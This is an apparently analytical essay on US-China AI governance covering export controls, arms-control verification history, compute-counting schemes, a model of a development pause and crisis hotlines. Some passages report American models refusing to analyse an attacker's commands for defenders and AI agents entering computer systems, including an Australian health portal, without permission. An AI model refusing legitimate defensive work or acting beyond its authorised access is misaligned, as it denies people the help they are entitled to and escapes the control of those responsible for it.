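| US chip rules, since 2022 | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment; since November 2026, large-scale rental | Diversion through other countries, small rentals, Chinese-made chips |
| US order of June 2026 | Two Anthropic models | Covered one company and lasted 19 days |
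| China's draft of October 2026 | 23 AI technologies | Exempts whatever is already public |

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles what CoCom controlled. They are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and buyers need a steady supply, which a government can cut off. A model is a file that a government cannot recall once thousands of people have downloaded it. The November rule also dropped an American control on the trained parameters of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was part of a January 2025 rule that no administration ever enforced. Nvidia had called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" in a statement quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

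The chip controls have slowed China without cutting it off. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked Chinese academics that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 that mentioned Huawei's alternative. Washington banned the A100's export in 2022, and Reuters could not tell whether China had bought the chips before then. A Chinese colonel who runs a research centre at a military university said the restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". Chinese military buyers are increasingly turning to contractors that promise to use only domestic chips, and if that continues, Washington will lose much of its leverage.

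Such controls could make war either less or more likely. They may keep better weapons out of Chinese hands, and a weaker opponent is less likely to start a war it expects to lose. But under Copeland's theory of trade, a state grows more dangerous when it expects to lose access to something it needs. CoCom was a poor test of this, because the Soviet Union had never depended much on Western trade. China, by contrast, built much of its AI industry on American chips and then lost access to the best of them.

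American policy has been too inconsistent for Beijing to know what to expect. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, the Commerce Department suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. Officials' willingness to trade away a control gives China a reason to keep negotiating and makes their claim that the control is vital to national security less convincing.

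### The case for shared technology

A rival country's AI models can also help with defence. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first tried American models, which refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safety rules did not distinguish defence from attack. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived one American company of its best available defence against another's agents. He grants that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws, but thinks officials should test models rather than judge them by their country of origin.

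OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the strictest filters. That weakens Sherman's argument somewhat, since American companies could give other trusted defenders the same access before an attack. But an organisation without that access would still benefit from a model it can run itself.

As Chinese models spread, American companies gain a stake in them too. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies adopting Chinese models and called the trend a security risk, according to an article in The Record. This kind of trade adds only modestly to what both countries would lose in a war, because a company that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after relations break down. Both countries would lose much more from an end to trade in chips and ordinary goods, and both governments are working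 to reduce that potential loss.

Better defences are the stronger part of the hopeful case. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and a defender and an attacker each have AI that finds 80 of them. If the two searches are independent, the attacker will find about 16 of the 20 flaws that remain after the defender has fixed its 80. If both use copies of the same model and it always finds the same 80, the attacker can use all of them until the defender fixes them, and none afterwards. When both sides have the same models, security therefore depends mostly on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find.

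Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations expects attackers to have the advantage over defenders at first. In an interview in Hendrix's *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026), he says criminals can use a new model immediately, while defenders have to protect a very large number of systems. The other guest, Graham Webster of Stanford University, thinks people worry too much about which country is ahead, because the United States and China have each been able to severely harm the other in cyberspace for years. He thinks the newer danger is that AI gives criminals and terrorists similar capabilities.

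Both governments have reason to fear such groups, and Webster thinks this could lead them to cooperate. Nguyen, who spent more than a decade on US–China cyber talks, doubts they will agree to anything until a major incident forces them to. The intrusions of 2026 were probably too small to force an agreement, and neither of the known victims was Chinese.

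## Checking an agreement on missiles and on AI

If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was keeping its promise. The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to develop ways of getting such proof, known as verification. In early 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so they discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a scientist. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

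### Satellites, then inspectors

The first limits on long-range missiles needed no inspectors because satellites could count the launchers. An attempt to freeze missile numbers in 1964 had failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. American analysts could easily tell them apart, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

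The first SALT agreement, signed in 1972 after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers on each side. Each government checked the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, known in the treaties as "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with these methods or hide launchers from them. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries put more warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing while they obeyed the agreement.

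The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy nearly 2,700 of them. American inspectors also spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, under this treaty and a later one. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how they X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors made similar checks in Utah.

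The inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which was legal but looked the same from the outside. They used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

Under START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, each side regularly declared its long-range weapons and where it kept them, and inspectors visited to check the declarations. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. On some of these visits, inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

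A few spot checks can expose large-scale cheating. If a country secretly put extra warheads on 20% of its missiles and inspectors checked ten missiles at random each year, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one violation in a year. If it cheated on only 2% of its missiles, the chance would be 18%, but so few extra warheads would hardly change the balance between two large arsenals.

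### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned the development and possession of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had already renounced its germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992.

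Inspections might not have caught the Soviet programme. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Members of the convention later tried to agree on an inspection system. The talks failed partly because of these problems and partly because of disputes over biodefence and export controls.

AI is dual-use in much the same way as biotechnology, so the Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for an AI agreement that relied on promises alone.

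### What followed New START

New START was failing well before it ended. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind. Russia later offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, without inspections. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without a deal (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

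Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that six months later the two countries were still not holding talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reported that the three leaders agreed in November to begin a dialogue on nuclear risks, but that China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

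Intelligence can replace some of what the inspectors did. The State Department judged from American intelligence alone that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, though it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes a system of "cooperative technical means", in which countries would use government or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and bombers. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, suggests that governments could also prove their restraint voluntarily, with open data and widely available monitoring tools.

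But a satellite that counts China's mobile launchers could also help an attacker find them, which is a greater danger to a small arsenal than to a large one.

### Why inspections can reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict between proof and secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the rival that a country is complying, but not so much that it endangers that country. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. Missile silos in 1972 required little openness, because a satellite picture was enough. Biological weapons would have required much more, because inspectors would have had to look inside laboratories and drug factories, and countries could safely allow little of that.

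Vaynman and Volpe explain why these values differ between technologies. A is higher when military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. B is lower when armed forces and industry use the technology for many purposes, because an inspector checking one use may learn about the others. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies this way, some in more than one period.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
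|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties that could begin with satellites alone | Warships, combat aircraft, tanks: some limits, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

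They call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone" for arms control. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show why. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1978 Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration later rejected the inspections a ban would have needed, because they could expose other military secrets.

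In June 1979, while these talks were making no progress, the same two governments signed a second SALT agreement on missiles, so bad relations alone cannot explain the failure to agree on satellites. This comparison is more persuasive than the overall count, because the dead zone contains only five technologies and the researchers used their own judgment to classify each one.

Technology alone does not explain why the Soviet Union refused inspections in the 1960s but accepted them in the 1987 INF Treaty. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary. Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed the treaty, had come to power two years earlier.

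Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI will look like civilian AI unless inspectors can study its inner workings, which few governments would allow. They suggest limiting what countries do with AI instead of what they possess, but a violation may then go unnoticed until it has done harm. However, their study left out components such as microprocessors, so it did not test agreements that would count chips, the kind most AI researchers now propose.

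### What inspectors could count

An AI model is easy to hide. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Even with the file, inspectors would struggle to determine what the model could do. Fujimoto and Benz note that missile inspectors relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat, whereas no similar test can detect a harmful AI system in advance.

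Training such a model is much harder to hide because it takes so many chips. American rules have used 10^26 operations as a threshold for the largest training runs. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would need about 29 days for a run of that size. They would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. A country that hid only 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years for the same run.

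*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) builds on this fact. An agreement would set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors would have to account for all compute above it. The paper considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could violate the agreement with ordinary processors or the graphics chips in home computers.

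Inspectors could already visit data centres to count chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as "currently deployable", though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A count also does not show what the chips are doing. The strictest form of auditing would combine surprise visits, hardware that reports its own use, and monitoring designed to detect active deception. The experts who proposed it say it is not yet feasible.

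A compute threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years the 1,000 hidden chips could do in about a year what would have taken them eight years when the agreement began. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more compute to reason about each question. Negotiators would therefore have to revise the threshold regularly, whereas missile silos could be counted the same way in 1982 as in 1972.

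### One scheme, step by step

Daley works through a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. It would not stop either from developing AI. Its purpose would be to give each country warning of the other's large training runs, in these steps:

1. The two governments choose a threshold for training runs and decide which chips to cover. National laws make AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters take part.
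2. A country declares any run above the threshold in advance. Carrying out such a run without declaring it, or without monitoring, breaks the agreement.
3. The companies keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips.
4. A technical secretariat, which both countries govern, receives selected records or reports and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence.
5. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat asks for managed access, a visit with agreed limits on what inspectors may see.
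6. The consequences follow rules that the governments set beforehand. They could include stricter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

A joint secretariat would be unusual for two rivals. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 61 verification mechanisms in agreements between two parties, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other. A neutral body might be easier to admit to a company's data centre than a rival's officials, but both governments would have to trust it with their secrets.

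The scheme is weakest against undeclared clusters. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. They rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes, and can then investigate a suspect site. A data centre is large and needs a lot of power, so spies and satellites might find one. But a country could spread a training run across several companies or rent chips abroad, in which case the scheme would need help from the countries that host them.

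Inspectors need to detect a secret training run before it finishes, because the country can then copy the model to many places and inspectors cannot take it back. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s would give them about a month. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity.

Inspectors who check chip records for compliance could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which facilities do national security work and how a leading company runs its experiments. Daley expects each government to restrict access for fear of spying, which would leave the other less certain and lead it to demand more access. He wants designers to separate proof of compliance from other information and let the inspected side check what inspectors collect. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody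 has shown that the method would work against a determined state.

A government would accept all this only if it valued being warned more than being able to surprise its rival. Daley acknowledges that a country that expects to win a decisive and lasting lead, as the United States might, would have little reason to join.

### How long a pause could hold

A pause in AI development would need even more trust than a warning system. The economist Li Gan models such a pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026). In the model, a leader and a follower both stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. Either could break the agreement in secret, and the other might not find out in time to restart its own programme.

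The model's follower is six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the second source provides 81% of its progress at the start. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows down as it gets closer. In a simplified version of the model with steady research, the time to catch up is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and u is the initial ratio of progress from learning to progress from the follower's own research. If u is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months.

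The time a follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes this doubles their compute every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can do research faster. It would need 8.61 months to catch up after 12 months of pause but only 5.74 after 24, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models would not have changed.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. A government gets a value of 2.5 if both countries pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If the chance of getting caught in time is q, and getting caught leads both countries to race, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q. That falls to 2.5 when q reaches about 32%, so monitoring can deter cheating without catching nearly every cheater.

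If monitoring produces discoveries at an average rate of m a month, the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To keep this chance at 32%, m has to rise as w falls. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race. Both conditions can be met only if w is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Does the agreement hold? |
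|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement can therefore hold until month 18.9, or only until month 10.9 if the leader would take two months to restart after discovering a violation. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit from month 18.9 to month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned three-year pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. If the cost doubles, the agreement cannot hold even at the start.

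Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, so these dates are not forecasts. The six-month gap and the 12 months to catch up come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. No evidence establishes how much governments value survival or control, or what monitoring would cost. When Gan replaces the assumed dangers of a race with the much higher ones in that group's scenario, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait, so its threat to restart would not be a deterrent.

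The model's follower also seems weaker than China. Its own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. If the figure were about 18%, which is probably closer to China's position, the follower would initially need 7.6 months to catch up, and the agreement would last only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months, and an agreement could begin only if monitoring became much cheaper.

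Another weakness is that the monitoring provides little safety. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger that it exposes secrets, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. Including that danger could have the same effect as doubling the cost of monitoring.

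Whatever the exact numbers, a pause that allows countries to keep adding chips becomes harder to enforce every month. A limit on new chips would slow this, and if compute stopped growing altogether, the follower would still need 12 months after two years of pause. The limit would be expensive because hospitals and businesses use the same chips, but inspectors can count chips. Gan's other remedy is for both countries to do the same amount of safety research under inspection, which makes the pause more valuable to them and extends it to month 25.5.

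### Whether China would cheat

Many American sceptics think China would sign an agreement and then break it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in the most capable models and would benefit from slowing everyone else down.

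Dodge and Hochberg consider real verification impossible. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They say that computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped, and they would rather deny China chips, cloud computing and chipmaking tools.

They are right about models and talent, but their argument about computing time conflicts with their proposal. To keep chips and cloud computing from China, American officials have to know where the chips are and who uses them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checking this with video inspections of data centres, audits of how much compute cloud providers supply to customers, and short-notice requests to return particular chips. A company that had diverted 5% of its chips would have a 92% chance of being unable to return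 at least one of 50 chosen at random. The same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

The Soviet and Russian record of compliance, which Dodge and Hochberg also cite and call extremely poor, is mixed. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. It also built a radar in Siberia that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but American satellites spotted it, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and took it down. The Soviet Union destroyed its INF missiles in front of inspectors. The United States accused Russia of developing a new banned missile only after those inspections had ended in 2001, and left the treaty in 2019. American officials found no large breach of New START, even after inspections stopped.

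Moscow thus cheated most where nobody was checking. Inspections may have prevented cheating elsewhere, but a government that plans to cheat will also try to avoid agreeing to them. China's response to proposed inspections would therefore give Washington a useful test of its intentions. Refusing all inspections would strengthen the sceptics' case, while accepting them would put China at real risk of getting caught if it cheated.

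But a country caught violating an agreement must also face consequences. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and failed to stop it. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if American leaders doubted the evidence or did not want to restart a dangerous race.

AI itself could make cheating easier to detect. Software could search satellite pictures for new data centres and compare power use, chip shipments and company records faster than human analysts. This would help most if fewer inspectors then had to enter sensitive sites. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that studies of such technology tend to concentrate on openness and neglect the risk to security. A program that can find a hidden training run in electricity records may also reveal when a company will release its next model. Governments could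 store the data and study it again years later with better AI.

AI could also help governments cheat. The monitoring would rely on software, and models like Mythos Preview have found flaws in programs that experts had trusted for decades. A government that could secretly alter its chip records might be safer from discovery under an agreement than without one, because its rival would trust the records.

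The methods therefore need testing before either country depends on them. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used their ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable, so Daley suggests short trials that could begin unofficially or separately in each country. Testing could start with American export controls, though Beijing may distrust methods that Washington first developed to keep chips out of China.

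## Hotlines and agreements, then and now

Two rivals can set up a hotline in months because it limits no weapons and exposes few secrets, while inspections take years to design. Tools like this help governments prevent or explain accidents, and they are the best support for the view that Washington and Beijing can build on what Washington and Moscow learned. The superpowers learned slowly, going through the Berlin and Cuban crises without any of the tools in the table, which measures time from the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949.

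| Tool | Agreed | Years after the Soviet test | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 1963 | 14 | The Cuban missile crisis, eight months earlier |
| Agreement on nuclear accidents | September 1971 | 22 | Fear that an accident or a false warning could start a war |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 1972 | 23 | Collisions and near misses between ships and aircraft |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | September 1987 | 38 | The tension of the early 1980s |

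### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's first long offer of a settlement took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full, because the American embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encrypt it and cable it in sections. Before Kennedy replied, Moscow radio broadcast a tougher offer. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his urgent telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. On 28 October, partly because diplomatic channels were too slow, Khrushchev used the radio to announce that he would withdraw the missiles.

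The hotline that followed was a teleprinter link, although films usually show a red telephone. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language. Writing avoided the mistakes an interpreter might make under pressure and gave leaders time to think before they answered. Operators exchanged test messages every hour to find any faults before a crisis.

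The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, became the first leader to use the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, still defence secretary, recalled that the duty officer called him because the line ended in the Pentagon and nobody had extended it to the White House. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin why the aircraft had been sent. Soviet commanders might otherwise have suspected an attack on Egypt, which Moscow was arming.

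Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see whether the aircraft did what Johnson had said they would do. An assurance is easy to send, so it is most convincing when the other side can check it against its own observations.

### Rules for ships and for accidents

American and Soviet crews spent much of the 1960s harassing each other at sea, cutting across ships' paths and flying low over decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in 1972.

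The agreement required ships watching the other navy to keep a safe distance and stay out of its formations. Commanders promised not to simulate attacks, for example by aiming guns at a passing ship, and to use agreed signals. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Agreed signals might have made a difference in 1962, when Washington told Moscow what its practice depth charges meant but the message apparently never reached the submarine captains.

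Neither navy needed inspectors, because crews could see and photograph dangerous manoeuvres against their ships. Serious incidents became rarer, and the yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped. But the agreement did not settle legal disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships sailing through Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

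The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is less famous, but it is closer to what Washington and Beijing need for AI. It specified which events the United States and the Soviet Union had to report to each other immediately. These were accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that could detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, unidentified objects on warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems.

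### American calls to Beijing

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, but Beijing and Washington did not agree on a presidential hotline until 1998, 34 years later. The equivalent gap for the United States and the Soviet Union was 14 years. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called a mistake. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for a week.

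On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The plane's 24 crew members made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, yet he spent hours trying to get anyone to return his calls.

The two militaries set up their own telephone link in 2008 and agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Beijing still closed channels when relations worsened. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between senior commanders and meetings on maritime safety while it fired missiles into the waters around the island. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing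 declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

Calls did get through on at least two tense occasions. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called General Li Zuocheng because intelligence suggested Chinese leaders feared an American attack, and assured him that none was coming. Beijing seems to take calls when it wants reassurance and refuse them to show anger. The US–Soviet hotline was more useful because both sides were willing to use it however bad relations were.

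Chinese officials justify their reluctance by arguing that crisis tools make the United States more willing to take risks near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. The argument is coherent. If a channel halved the chance that a close encounter turned into a clash, but American forces responded by tripling the number of encounters, the total risk would rise by half. But American patrols continued while the channels were closed, so the patrols probably do not depend much on them.

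Biden and Xi restored the military channels at a meeting in California in November 2023. In July 2024, China halted separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They announced no agreement or second meeting. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

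The statement set up no way to check compliance, but it probably doesn't need one as much as a limit on weapons would. Neither leader gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war, and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of such decisions. The statement's narrow scope is a more important weakness, because a leader who alone decides whether to launch may still depend on AI to detect an attack, much as Perimeter's officers depended on its sensors.

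### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) describes this as the first visit by an American president in nine years. He and Xi discussed AI and agreed to open a dialogue between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese state media had already been repeating.

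The two governments gave different accounts of the rest of the meeting. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the White House said the leaders had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, but Chinese statements did not affirm this. One side's report of a private conversation is therefore weak evidence of an agreement. The same problem arose over AI in November.

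The first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports the dialogue but gives no details of what the officials discussed.

Xi then visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. Under the seventh, the governments would hold an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The ministry also said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

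The American list, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appears to reprint, describes the AI dialogue and the incident channel in almost the same words as the Chinese list, but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. According to the American list, the two leaders agreed to use that term, yet the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but it suggests that the two sides did not work from a single text.

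Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also wanted a direct channel for each side to alert the other to serious incidents.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

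Hours before the meeting on 19 November, Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had said that the lack of global rules posed an "enormous risk". Trump's position does not rule out a deal with China alone. After the meeting he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He did not specify the guardrails, and added that "whoever wins SI wins".

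The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is more general and has nothing about AI in military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

That part came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks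 included the agreement.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The reported agenda is mostly trade, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### What the incident channel lacks

Neither government has published a definition of an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether it would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Experts who spoke to VOA disagree about how serious an event should be to count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects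 the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The difference would have mattered in 2026 if an OpenAI agent had entered a Chinese health portal as it entered the Australian one. Triolo's trigger would have required a report, and Chan's probably would not have. A low threshold could give officials too many minor cases to handle, but a high one would leave out intrusions that do little damage and look like spying. The 1971 agreement suggests another approach, naming the most important systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A rule for such systems could apply even if the intruder did no damage.

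The public documents also don't identify who would answer. Bessent leads the trade talks in which the first AI dialogue took place, but a treasury department is poorly suited to handle a report of an AI agent in a missile-warning network. Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' AI safety institutes or in new regulators. In 1967 the Americans could solve their problem by running a line from the Pentagon to the White House, but an official who receives a report about an AI agent must also be able to judge whether the explanation makes sense.

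Governments cannot report what companies have not told them. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The main federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

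China has stronger regulators, but Lee and Hedlin find that several agencies share responsibility for AI safety and some lack technical skill. Many of the most skilled people work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. Beijing could probably force a company to explain an incident once officials knew about it, but finding out in time may be harder.

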